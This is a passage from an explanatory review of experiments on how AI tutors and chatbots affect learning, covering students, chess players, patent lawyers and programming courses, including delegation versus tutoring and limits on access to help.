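Immediately afterwards, all the students took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 205 of them returned for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same subject, also without help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in between. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

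| Measure | Average without AI | Gain with access to AI | Chance of so large a difference if AI had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) | 2% |
| Test, a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) | 7% |
| Essay, same day, written with AI | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 points (0.34 SD) | 2% |
| Essay, a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 points (0.24 SD) | 8% |

Access to AI raised scores by about four-tenths of a question on each test. Students without AI improved by only 1.02 SD over the whole session, so access added roughly a quarter to what students learned. About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account. For those who did, Contractor and Reyes estimate gains of 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

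The first essay is a poor measure of learning, because ChatGPT wrote some of it. A program that detects AI-generated text flagged about 7% of the text from students without AI and 29% from students with it. In the second essay, this difference in flagged text disappeared, and the students who had used AI a week earlier still wrote somewhat better. They improved most in their use of evidence, by 0.35 standard deviations.

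The evidence for lasting gains is weaker than the evidence for immediate ones. Both results from the second week narrowly miss the usual standard, which is a probability below 5% in the last column of the table. They also come from the same students, so the essay result doesn't independently confirm the test result. Still, both are in the same direction as the first test result, and the gain on the second test is not significantly smaller than on the first.

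Cheating may have inflated the immediate result. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, for example by looking up answers. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains about a fifth of the gain. When they exclude students who admitted cheating, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Neither supervisors nor students reported any cheating in the second week, so cheating is less likely to have affected the later score, which is also more relevant to learning.

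### More reading or better reading?

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but they used the time differently. Students without AI reported spending 53% of it on writing and 44% on reading and searching. Students with AI reported spending about 5 percentage points less on writing and 4 more on reading and searching. They also spent less time drafting and slightly more time editing, probably because some were revising text from ChatGPT.

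This shift is too small to explain the gain by itself, since 4 percentage points of the session is only about a minute and a half. Even if students without AI had learned everything from the 15 minutes they spent reading and searching, another minute and a half at the same rate would have added about 0.1 SD, compared with the 0.28 SD that Contractor and Reyes found. Apart from the part due to cheating, most of the rest must have come from learning more per minute. The students' questions fit this explanation. The most common use of ChatGPT was asking it to explain something, which more than half of those with access did. One typed, "how might the cas9 attach to the wrong spot in crispr".

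They also enjoyed the task more, by about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale, although this result is statistically weak too. They rated their own learning no higher than the other students rated theirs.

One likely reason an ordinary chatbot helped these students, when the similar GPT Base harmed the maths students in Turkey, is that the tasks were different. The Turkish students who asked for answers skipped the practice they needed for the exam. The Middlebury tests mostly covered facts and concepts that students could learn by reading and asking questions as well as by drafting an essay, so having the chatbot write a paragraph for them did less harm to their learning.

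The fixed 35 minutes at Middlebury also removed the main temptation, which was to finish early and do something else. Strömberg and colleagues' students in China could do that with their homework, but the Middlebury students had little else to do in the lab. Contractor and Reyes accept that many students use AI to save time in ordinary coursework, and they don't conclude that wider use will raise learning overall.

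### Why delegation can cancel the benefit of a tutor

Contractor and Reyes also give a mathematical model of how the same chatbot can help one student and hold back another. In the model, a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. She learns from both, and writing also produces the essay. She cares about what she learns and how good the essay is. AI can act as a tutor, which increases what she learns from each unit of research. It can also write the essay for her, in which case her own work no longer improves it.

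Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of effort on either activity gives her one unit of knowledge. She values each unit of knowledge and each point of essay quality at 1. A unit of writing adds one point to the essay, and a unit of knowledge adds half a point, because people write better about what they understand. Each unit of knowledge is therefore worth 1.5 to her in total.

Each task gets more tiring as she puts more effort into it. Suppose that after *x* units of effort on a task, the burden of a little more is *x* per unit. She stops when this burden equals the benefit. Each unit of research gives her knowledge worth 1.5, so she does 1.5 units of research. Each unit of writing gives her the same knowledge plus an essay point worth 1, so she does 2.5 units of writing. Altogether she gains 4 units of knowledge.

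Suppose an AI tutor increases what she learns from research by half. Each unit of research is then worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so she does more research and learns more from each unit. If the AI also writes her essay, knowledge is worth only 1 to her, because it no longer improves what she hands in. She then does less research than with the tutor alone, and writes only enough to help herself learn, for instance by taking notes.

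| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| AI as tutor | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.25 + 2.5 ≈ 5.9 |
| AI as tutor and essay writer | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 ≈ 3.3 |

The tutor is equally good in the last two rows, but the student who delegates the essay learns less than she would without AI. A better tutor could make up for that loss. If the tutor doubled what she learned from research, she would gain 5 units even if she delegated the essay, and 8.5 if she wrote it herself.

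She may also delegate when the AI writes worse than she does. With the first tutor, her own essay would score about 5.4 points, but she would accept any AI essay that scored above about 4, because it would save her so much effort. The more she values knowledge, the better the AI's essay has to be before she delegates. In the experiment, the lottery gave students a reason to learn the material even if ChatGPT wrote their essays, which a course that grades only the essay doesn't do.

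Contractor and Reyes designed the model to account for results they already had, so its agreement with those results is weak evidence for it. It also assumes that AI explanations make research more productive, which is part of what we want to know. Its predictions for different kinds of user are more informative. Students who delegate should have an advantage in the essay they write with AI, but lose it when they write alone.

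### Tutoring users, mixed users and delegators

To check this prediction, a research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% used it only for tutoring, such as explanations or feedback on their own writing. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The remaining few had conversations unrelated to the task. The table compares each group with the students who had no access to AI, in standard deviations:

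| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First test | First essay (with AI) | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring only | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Delegation only | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The results match the model's prediction. The delegators submitted by far the best essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later. The tutoring users' first essays were hardly better than those of students without AI, but these users still seemed slightly ahead in the second week.

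But there were only seven delegators, and their later test scores are so uncertain that they may have learned as much as anyone else. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and the delegators may have cared less about the subject. They were not simply weaker students, since they got 43% of answers right on the test before the session, compared with 27% for the tutoring users. It is also hard to say who counts as a delegator. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in that group.

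The mixed users did well on the tests even though ChatGPT wrote part of their essays. Asking for explanations may therefore matter more than never asking for text, but 20 students are too few to be sure.

Experiments that randomly assign how learners use AI give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners towards using an AI as a tutor. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests than learners who had the same AI but weren't steered this way.

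### What students expect from AI

At the end of the experiment, students estimated how many questions they had answered correctly on the second test, and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. Students without access to AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain of 3.9 points. Students with access estimated a gain of 3.0 points.

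Experience with AI may have corrected the students' expectations, although some students without access may have misunderstood the question and imagined having ChatGPT during the test. The students with access still overestimated how much AI had helped others, believing it had raised their scores by 11.2 points. An average can be accurate even if most individual estimates are wrong, so these results don't show that a particular student can tell how much she has learned from an AI.

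The students did understand that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it. When asked about its effect in college, 55% brought this up. They most often named explanation as a benefit and taking shortcuts as a harm.

### AI tutors compared with human teaching

Students without AI may have a teacher as well as a text, so it also matters how AI tutoring compares with good teaching. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students spend class time solving and discussing problems, in a college physics course. Students learned more with the AI tutor. However, Contractor and Reyes point out that the students could choose how long to spend, so the result doesn't isolate how much they learned per minute. Kestin, Miller and colleagues also designed their tutor around research on teaching,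 so an ordinary chatbot might not do as well.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used AI tutors with much less preparation. Its 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, practised for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test that many graduate schools use for admissions. Each took a 27-question test in either maths or verbal reasoning, spent an hour in a randomly assigned condition, and then took a second test with new questions. During that hour, some worked with one of 13 AI tutors by text chat, some had a video call with an expert human tutor, and the rest watched videos unrelated to the GRE.

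The AI tutors were language models with simple instructions. They had access to each student's mistakes, planned a lesson and wrote practice problems. Compared with the unrelated videos, they raised scores by about 6 percentage points, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers. On average, students with an AI tutor gained 0.6 points less than those with a human tutor, with a plausible range from 2.2 points less to 1.0 more. Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutor equivalent because this range falls within the margin they had set, about 4 points either way.

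That margin is generous, at about two-thirds of the whole benefit of AI tutoring. But even at the worst end of the plausible range, AI tutoring would have roughly two-thirds of the benefit of human tutoring. The overall figure also combines different results for maths and verbal reasoning. AI and human tutoring were equivalent by the same standard in maths but not in verbal reasoning, where students with human tutors gained more on average in all three areas tested.

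The cheapest AI tutor, Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents per session, while an hour with a human tutor typically costs $75. Its students' learning gains were statistically equivalent to those of students with human tutors. However, Northcutt and colleagues tested for equivalence separately for each AI tutor without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the tutors could have passed by luck.

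*StudentBench* gave students the second test straight after the lesson, so it did not measure how much they remembered later. The comparison group did no GRE work during the hour, so the 6 points are the benefit of an hour's lesson over no study. An hour alone with a practice book might have produced part of that benefit.

The students also practised a lot during the lessons, so explanation probably wasn't the only cause of their gains. In the maths sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages. Those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems improved more. These are only correlations, but they fit the evidence that people learn by producing answers themselves.

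Chess players have practised with machines for much longer. Home chess computers went on sale in 1977 and reached some countries years before others. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) treated this uneven spread as a natural experiment, in which outside events divide people into groups roughly as a researcher might. They compared players who could get the computers with players who could not yet, and concluded that the machines helped people improve by standing in for scarce human training partners.

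Countries that got chess computers early may have differed in other ways that affected their players, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. Its advantage is that players had to win their games without the machine. The computers explained very little; they gave players an opponent at any hour, but players still had to find their own moves.

### Whether working adults keep their gains

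Most people who use AI at work want a finished product, and any learning is a by-product. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI assistant for drafting patents, and followed the whole group for three months. All but one of the researchers worked at Google. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the assistant improved the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The attorneys who graded the drafts did not know which lawyers had used AI.

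At the end of the study, the lawyers also reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* found that senior lawyers who had used the assistant for 90 days showed better judgement than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but they had more strong results and more weak ones.

Senior lawyers may have benefited because they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, so each suggestion gave them some practice in judging. A junior lawyer who can't yet tell the difference may accept bad suggestions along with good ones. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Autor's warning that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence".

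But the evidence about junior lawyers is thin. A Korean summary of the study, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports a gain of 0.45 SD for senior lawyers, but only 24 juniors did the review without AI, and seven of them were in the comparison group. One unusually good or bad lawyer among those seven could change the result. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

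Beginners in law can also keep some of what they gain from using AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students used AI to bring together legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Students who used AI early in the process did better later, even when they no longer had it.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) studied 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. The participants read an email from a fictional boss, consulted several sources, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the task without AI, including one about the root cause of the problem.

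The assistant raised scores on the main task by 1.24 SD for people with less education and 0.83 SD for people with more, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. On the follow-up questions, the less educated group kept a gain of only 0.17 SD. The more educated group's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among people who had used the assistant, the more educated scored 0.20 SD higher on these questions.

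Less educated people in Argentina kept a little of their gain, while the junior lawyers kept none on average. But the two tests measured different things. The participants in Argentina answered questions about a problem they had just worked on, and remembering it doesn't mean they could diagnose another. Cruces and colleagues say their test did not measure general skill. The lawyers had to use their judgement after three months, which is much closer to what employers mean by expertise.

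The records from Argentina also show that people who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task whether or not they put much effort into it. On the follow-up questions, which measured what people had retained, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the task. People chose how hard to work, so the more motivated ones may have done better anyway, but the pattern fits Salomon and colleagues' emphasis on mindful engagement.

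## Who controls the help, and how much is given

The designer of an AI tutor has to decide when help comes, how much of the answer it reveals, and what the learner must do first. In most of the experiments described so far, learners made these decisions, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener than those who asked for answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same AI and changing only the rules for using it. Bastani and colleagues' GPT Tutor changed several rules at once, so it doesn't quite do this.

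### A button that shows the best move

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) examines who should decide when learners get help. As Glessmer (2026) explains in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the researchers recruited 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. For 12 weeks, the players trained at home on a custom app alongside their usual coaching. They played against a chess engine that matched their level and took tests without its help.

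Whenever a player reached a critical position, the app alerted them that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or revealed the missed move and explained why it mattered. Everyone received these alerts, but a randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

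Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the two groups had equal help. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* contrasts guidance at set intervals with help on request, as if only the timing differed. The project's own page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, shows that the help was unequal, because players who could request help also had the same alerts as everyone else.

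The experiment therefore changed two things at once. Players with the button had more control, and they could also see a solution before trying to find it, which the alerts never allowed. We can't tell how they would have done with a button that gave only hints.

Players who had only the alerts improved by 64%, while those who also had the button improved by 30%. Glessmer reports that both groups learned more than club members who didn't take part, though the players who volunteered may have been keener to begin with. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the gap remained in tests several weeks after the training ended. A contrast effect from losing the button would probably have worn off by then.

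In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis traces the loss in learning to requests for help with positions that were difficult for a player but within reach. Requests on trivial positions, or on ones far beyond the player, made little difference. This is plausible, since players would have found the obvious moves anyway and could not have solved the hardest positions alone. But the players chose when to ask for help, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

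Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made their training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer games would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, which would explain a little under half of the difference between the groups. The rest would have to come from learning less in each game.

### Why knowing better didn't help

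The players understood the drawback of asking for tips. One said that using the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Yet requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. When the researchers asked players what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer in that group.

Motivation gave partial protection: players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment lost much less from having the button, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Skill gave no protection. That result is compatible with Autor and colleagues' finding that senior lawyers gained from an AI assistant while junior lawyers on average did not. A lawyer's expertise helps in judging doubtful suggestions, but a strong chess engine makes very few of those. The chess players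 needed to resist good advice, which takes self-control more than expertise.

An option can harm people even if they never use it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of junior researchers who are tempted by immediate rewards and find self-control difficult. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose working out a hard position is worth 10 to a player, and pressing a help button is worth 6. If the effort of resisting the button takes away 3, she resists and ends up with 7. If it takes away 5, she presses the button and gets 6. In both cases she would be better off without the button, because she would get the full 10. However, the paper also finds cases in which AI leads people to acquire more skill.

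People may also ask for help at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, analysed records from 52,000 players on an online chess platform. The players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures was associated with better play later, and feedback on successes with worse play. The app in the 12-week experiment removed this choice by giving feedback after every critical position, whether or not the player had found the move.

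### Free access to a chatbot in economics

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested 334 students at a laboratory in Berlin and found that learners did worse if they had to work alone first. The researchers had expected them to do better.

The students first read an excerpt from an economics textbook and took a baseline test on it. They then had 25 minutes to study a second excerpt. One group had only the textbook, another also had a chatbot throughout, and a third got the chatbot after 10 minutes of reading. The chatbot used GPT-4 and drew its answers from the course material. Nobody could take notes, open other websites or finish early. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the book or the chatbot, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

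| Access to the chatbot | Average reading time before the first question to it | Gain over textbook alone |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 5.7 minutes | 0.34 SD |
| After 10 minutes | 11.2 minutes | 0.13 SD |

Across both chatbot groups, access raised scores by 0.23 SD. The gain for students who had to wait could have been due to chance. After adjustment for other differences between students, those with immediate access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. Fischer and colleagues call this difference significant in their summary, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 6.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The results are good evidence that the delay didn't help and weaker evidence that it lowered scores.

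Students with immediate access still read the book for nearly six minutes before asking anything, then asked more questions as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chatbot appeared. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the questions had piled up during the compulsory reading, when an early answer would have made the remaining pages easier to follow.

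The students would have timed the AI's help badly. When asked how long someone should read before turning to the AI, they suggested 15 to 17 minutes on average, longer than the delay that failed to help.

The chatbot mainly helped students who said they rarely put off important work and didn't mind being bored. Fischer and colleagues treat these comparisons as only suggestive, because they made several and each group was small. Still, the comparisons are consistent with the finding that motivation partly protected the chess players.

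### Explaining the difference

In both experiments, people with help on demand did better than people who had no AI training or tutoring. The results differ on whether limiting access makes the help more useful.

Duration may be part of the explanation. The chess players' requests more than doubled over 12 weeks, and a 25-minute session is too short for such a habit to develop. The Berlin students also took their test straight away, so we don't know what they remembered a week later. But harm can appear quickly. Liu and colleagues found that people did worse alone after about 10 minutes with an AI that supplied answers.

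**Incentives** differed between the two groups. The chess players could earn bonuses of up to $150, so a lack of reward doesn't explain their behaviour. But they trained at home and could play fewer games, while the Berlin students had to stay until the end and knew that a paid test was minutes away. This difference might help explain why the chess players with the button practised less, but not why their losses were concentrated on positions within reach.

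The task and the kind of help seem more important. Chess players improve by finding moves, and the button gave them the moves. The Berlin students were trying to understand a text and had not yet seen the test questions, so they could not ask the chatbot for the answers. They could ask for a summary and skip some reading, but the chatbot's explanations still covered the material they needed to learn.

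An experiment in Barcelona is a useful comparison because its students also read texts for less than an hour. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, gave 105 students three short texts about social media and self-image. Each text came with three multiple-choice questions, and students had to answer each one correctly before seeing the next. After a drawing activity to clear their short-term memory, they answered similar questions without AI.

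| Access to the chatbot | Requests per student | Final score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| When a program allowed it | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Never | 0 | 5.3 |

In Barcelona, unrestricted access went with the lowest scores. The main difference from Berlin is that these students had practice questions a chatbot could answer, and the researchers had encouraged them to use it however they liked, including by pasting in the questions. We would expect this result if unrestricted access is harmful mainly when learners can get answers to the exercises they are supposed to learn from. However, no experiment has yet varied only whether learners can get those answers. The Barcelona researchers also assigned whole sessions to each condition, and with only nine sessions, an unusually strong or weak group could have affected the results.

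### A program that decides when to allow AI

The program in Barcelona used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that earn more reward. It tracked how often a student had failed the current question, how long they had spent on the task and whether they had used AI on earlier tasks. At each step it could open access to the chatbot or keep it closed, and once opened, access lasted until the next text.

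Rotter and colleagues used theories of learning to decide when to reward the program. It gained points when a student completed a task, got access to AI after a period of struggle, or alternated between working with AI and without it. It lost points if the student took too long or got access too early. The researchers trained it on simulated students, whose behaviour they had modelled partly on a pilot with nine people.

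The program learned to follow its designers' theories efficiently. Its reward didn't include scores on a later test, so it never learned from experience which timing helps people remember more. We need the results from real students to tell whether the designers' theories are right.

The results favour limiting access, but they provide little evidence that the limited access helped students learn. Students whose access the program controlled did no better than those who never had AI, and 43% of the students with controlled access didn't use it, either because the program never allowed it or because they chose not to. The controlled-access group made fewer mistakes during practice than students without AI and worked slightly faster, but neither difference remained significant after Rotter and colleagues adjusted for gender. Perhaps the program mostly preserved the learning that students would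 have done anyway.

Hamsa Bastani suggests simpler limits in the Wharton article, such as a 30-second wait before each hint or a fixed number of hints per session. A short wait gives learners time to try each problem without leaving them stuck for long. In Berlin, students who were confused on the first page had to wait several minutes for help, which may be what went wrong there.

### How much of the answer to reveal

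*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with logic puzzles that found no simple rule that smaller hints are safer for learning than full solutions.

In one experiment, 132 American adults with university degrees worked on puzzles that asked them to put six objects in order using a set of clues. They first worked alone for about 8 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, one group still had no AI, a second could ask an AI for the position of one randomly chosen object in each puzzle, and a third could ask for the positions of three. Then everyone worked alone again. The AI was always right, but using it reduced the point for a correct solution by a fifth.

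Six objects can be arranged in 720 orders. Before the solver uses any clues, a hint that gives the position of one object leaves 120 possible orders, and a hint that gives three positions leaves only six. So the solver still had to work out most of the puzzle after the smaller hint, but little of it after the larger one. The smaller hint could even repeat something already obvious from the clues.

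Wu and colleagues measured skill as the number of objects people placed correctly per minute. In the final phase, people who had been able to reveal three positions did about as well on average as those who had never had AI. Those who had been able to reveal only one did worse, although a difference that large would occur by chance 8% of the time. Revealing one position also didn't improve their results while they had that help. Wu and colleagues think it interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much simpler.

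The average for the larger hint conceals a difference between weaker and stronger solvers, whom the researchers separated by their scores in the first phase:

| Condition | Weaker solvers, final phase | Stronger solvers, final phase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.36 per minute | 4.82 per minute |
| AI reveals three positions | 2.63 per minute | 5.19 per minute |

Weaker solvers asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for stronger solvers, and spent less of their time thinking alone. They were also more confident that they had found a strategy, despite doing worse. The pattern is tentative because each cell of the table had only about 20 people. It also differs from the chess results, where skill gave no protection. This may be because half a solution leaves a capable solver some reasoning to do, whereas the chess button left none.

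How much people used the help also mattered. Wu and colleagues compared people who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles with people who had started at a similar level and never asked. In the final phase, the heavy users placed 4.15 objects correctly per puzzle and took 116 seconds, while those who never asked placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. Light users did no worse than similar people who never asked. The study matched people on initial performance but not on motivation, so people who were losing interest may have both asked for more help and learned less.

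The chess alerts show that a hint can be useful while revealing very little. They marked the positions that deserved more thought without giving any part of the solution, and an explanation followed once the player had made a choice. The puzzle hint revealed part of the answer, but that part was often of little use. So a hint's effect on learning depends less on how much it reveals than on whether it leads the learner to do the relevant thinking.

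### Making learners do part of the work

Designers can also leave the AI as it is and give learners another task alongside it, such as taking notes. Kreijkes and colleagues (2025) tested this with secondary school students in *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking on Reading Comprehension and Memory*. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) summarises the experiment. Some students studied a text by asking a chatbot questions about it, some took notes, and some did both. On tests three days later, students who had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, did better than those who had only used the chatbot.

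The most helpful comparison here is between chatbot users who took notes and those who didn't, because both groups had the same AI. Taking notes made students select and rephrase what they had read, while students who only asked questions could leave this to the chatbot. But Contractor and Reyes point out that students could choose how long to spend, so the note-takers may have remembered more partly because they studied for longer.

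Another approach is to tell learners what to ask. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared construction students who reviewed material with slides, with AI alone, or with AI and a five-step set of prompts based on a theory of learning. Students who used AI alone did about as well as those who used slides. Hou and colleagues conclude that the benefit of AI depends on how students structure their interaction with it.

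Experiments in programming courses give less reason for confidence. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) studied 58 graduate students in a robotics course. For two lab sessions, some used ChatGPT freely while others used a version that guided them to write better prompts. In a third session, everyone could use ChatGPT freely. The groups did not differ in performance or learning. Students who wrote clear prompts aimed at understanding the code tended to make larger gains. Those with the structured version wrote such prompts more often, but stopped in the third session. Most didn't see the point of the structured version and resisted changing how they worked.

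*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) found a similar link among 65 programming students. Those who wrote good prompts aimed at understanding learned more than average, though they did about as well as everyone else on the task itself. Writing good prompts was not linked to learning on its own. Because the students chose their own prompts, those who wanted to understand the code may have learned more because of that motivation, not their prompts.

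Teaching students how to prompt can still affect what they type weeks later. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial of three forms of brief instruction against none, with 431 students in an introductory programming course. Researchers scored the students' prompts on several features, including whether they told the AI what role to play. Immediately after the instruction, scores on that feature had risen by 46 to 60 percentage points in the groups that received it and hardly at all in the group that didn't. Six weeks later, the gains had shrunk to between 5 and 23 points. The groups did equally well in the final exam.

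The same thing can happen when the restrictions are built into the tutor. Bassner and colleagues compared programming students who used a scaffolded tutor, which gives support in steps, with students who used ordinary ChatGPT or no AI. They summed up the result in their title, *Less stress, better scores, same learning*. Withholding answers may prevent the harm that answers do, but it isn't enough to make students learn more than they would without the tutor.

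Together, these experiments suggest that changing the wording of prompts is a weak way to improve learning. A student can copy a recommended prompt and ignore the reply. It is harder to take useful notes without thinking about the text, which may be why the note-taking experiment had clearer results.

### Choosing the problem instead of the help

A trial in Taipei varied the practice problems students were given and kept the chatbot's rules the same. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, a five-month Python course taken by 1,047 students at ten high schools. All of them had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, solved practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard within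 each module. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

Older tutoring programs often track whether a student has mastered a skill by recording only right and wrong answers. This works badly for programming, because beginners rarely get a program right at the first attempt, often because of a missing bracket or a typing mistake. A program that counted each of these as a failure would conclude that nobody ever learned anything. Chung and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that also uses students' edits and conversations:

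1. **Make a first guess.** A model trained on data from a pilot study uses a student's survey answers, and results from earlier modules where available, to estimate what the student knows. The estimate has three parts: how well the student performs at the start, how well they could eventually perform, and how quickly they learn.
2. **Keep several possibilities open.** The algorithm holds many versions of this estimate at once, each with a probability. One might describe a student who knows little but learns fast, and another a student who knows more but learns slowly.
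3. **Plan ahead.** It simulates many possible sequences of the next few problems, using four levels of difficulty, and finds the sequence that should lead to the best performance.
4. **Set one problem.** It gives the student only the first problem in that sequence.
5. **Look at how the student solved it.** A language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made, ignoring edits that only changed the spacing, for example. It also judges whether the student asked the chatbot for understanding or just for the answer.
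6. **Update and repeat.** The algorithm raises the probability of the versions that fit this evidence, lowers the others, and plans again from the new estimate.

The update in step 6 multiplies the old probability of each version by the probability of the new evidence under that version, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are just two versions, a fast learner and a slow one, each with a probability of 50%. The student then needs five serious attempts at a problem. If a slow learner would need that many 40% of the time and a fast learner only 10%, the probability that she is a slow learner rises to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%. The algorithm will then probably choose an easier problem than it would have otherwise.

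At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person with no digital devices. Chung and colleagues analysed the results of 770 students, excluding those who dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some whose programme was not comparable. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher than those with the fixed one. The exclusions could have biased this result, but the two groups lost students at similar rates.

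Chung and colleagues translate the gain into six to nine months of schooling, which is probably too generous. They divide 0.15 SD by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in high-performing countries gain in a typical school year. But scores on an exam in one newly taught subject may be easier to raise than the broad skills that students build over a year. Every student had the chatbot, so the gain comes from the sequence alone, and the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

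Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. A fixed sequence suits an average student, so it may move too fast for many beginners. In the pilot study, harder problems were associated with better exam results only among students who had programmed before, but that analysis included just 28 students.

The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent longer on the platform and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain. But effort was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the gain. If it did, the algorithm worked mainly by keeping students trying, and they may have learned no more per minute than the other group.

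The adaptive sequence also led students to ask the chatbot for more explanations and fewer answers, even though the chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone. A language model measured this by scoring their conversations. A student who can almost solve a problem has a reason to ask about the one step she is missing, but if the problem is far beyond her, she may have little to ask for except the solution.

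## What happens in real courses and across the studies

An AI tutor that helps students in a supervised session can still fail to help them in a course. In the session, the tutor is already open and students have little else to do, but over a semester they may never open it. Students who do use it may ask it questions they would otherwise have asked a teacher or a classmate, or looked up in the course materials. Even if the tutor's answers are good, they may learn less from it than they would have from those sources.

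A good tutor can look ineffective just because few students use it. Suppose a tutor raises learning by 0.3 SD among students who use it, but only 15% do. If it has no effect on the others, the class average rises by 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 SD, which few trials are large enough to detect.

### Tutors that students ignore

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned students practised maths on the Khan Academy website during their daily remedial sessions, with help available from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The researchers had it set up to coach students without giving them answers.

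Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as students gain from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all students (96%) tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, at least once. But the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested prompt. Unlike many of the students in Turkey, these students weren't copying solutions.

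Older learning software has the same trouble. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the "five-percent problem", education researchers' rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a program as its makers recommend. Studies that report results for just that 5% can make a program look excellent, because those students would probably have worked hard anyway.

### The University of Maryland trial

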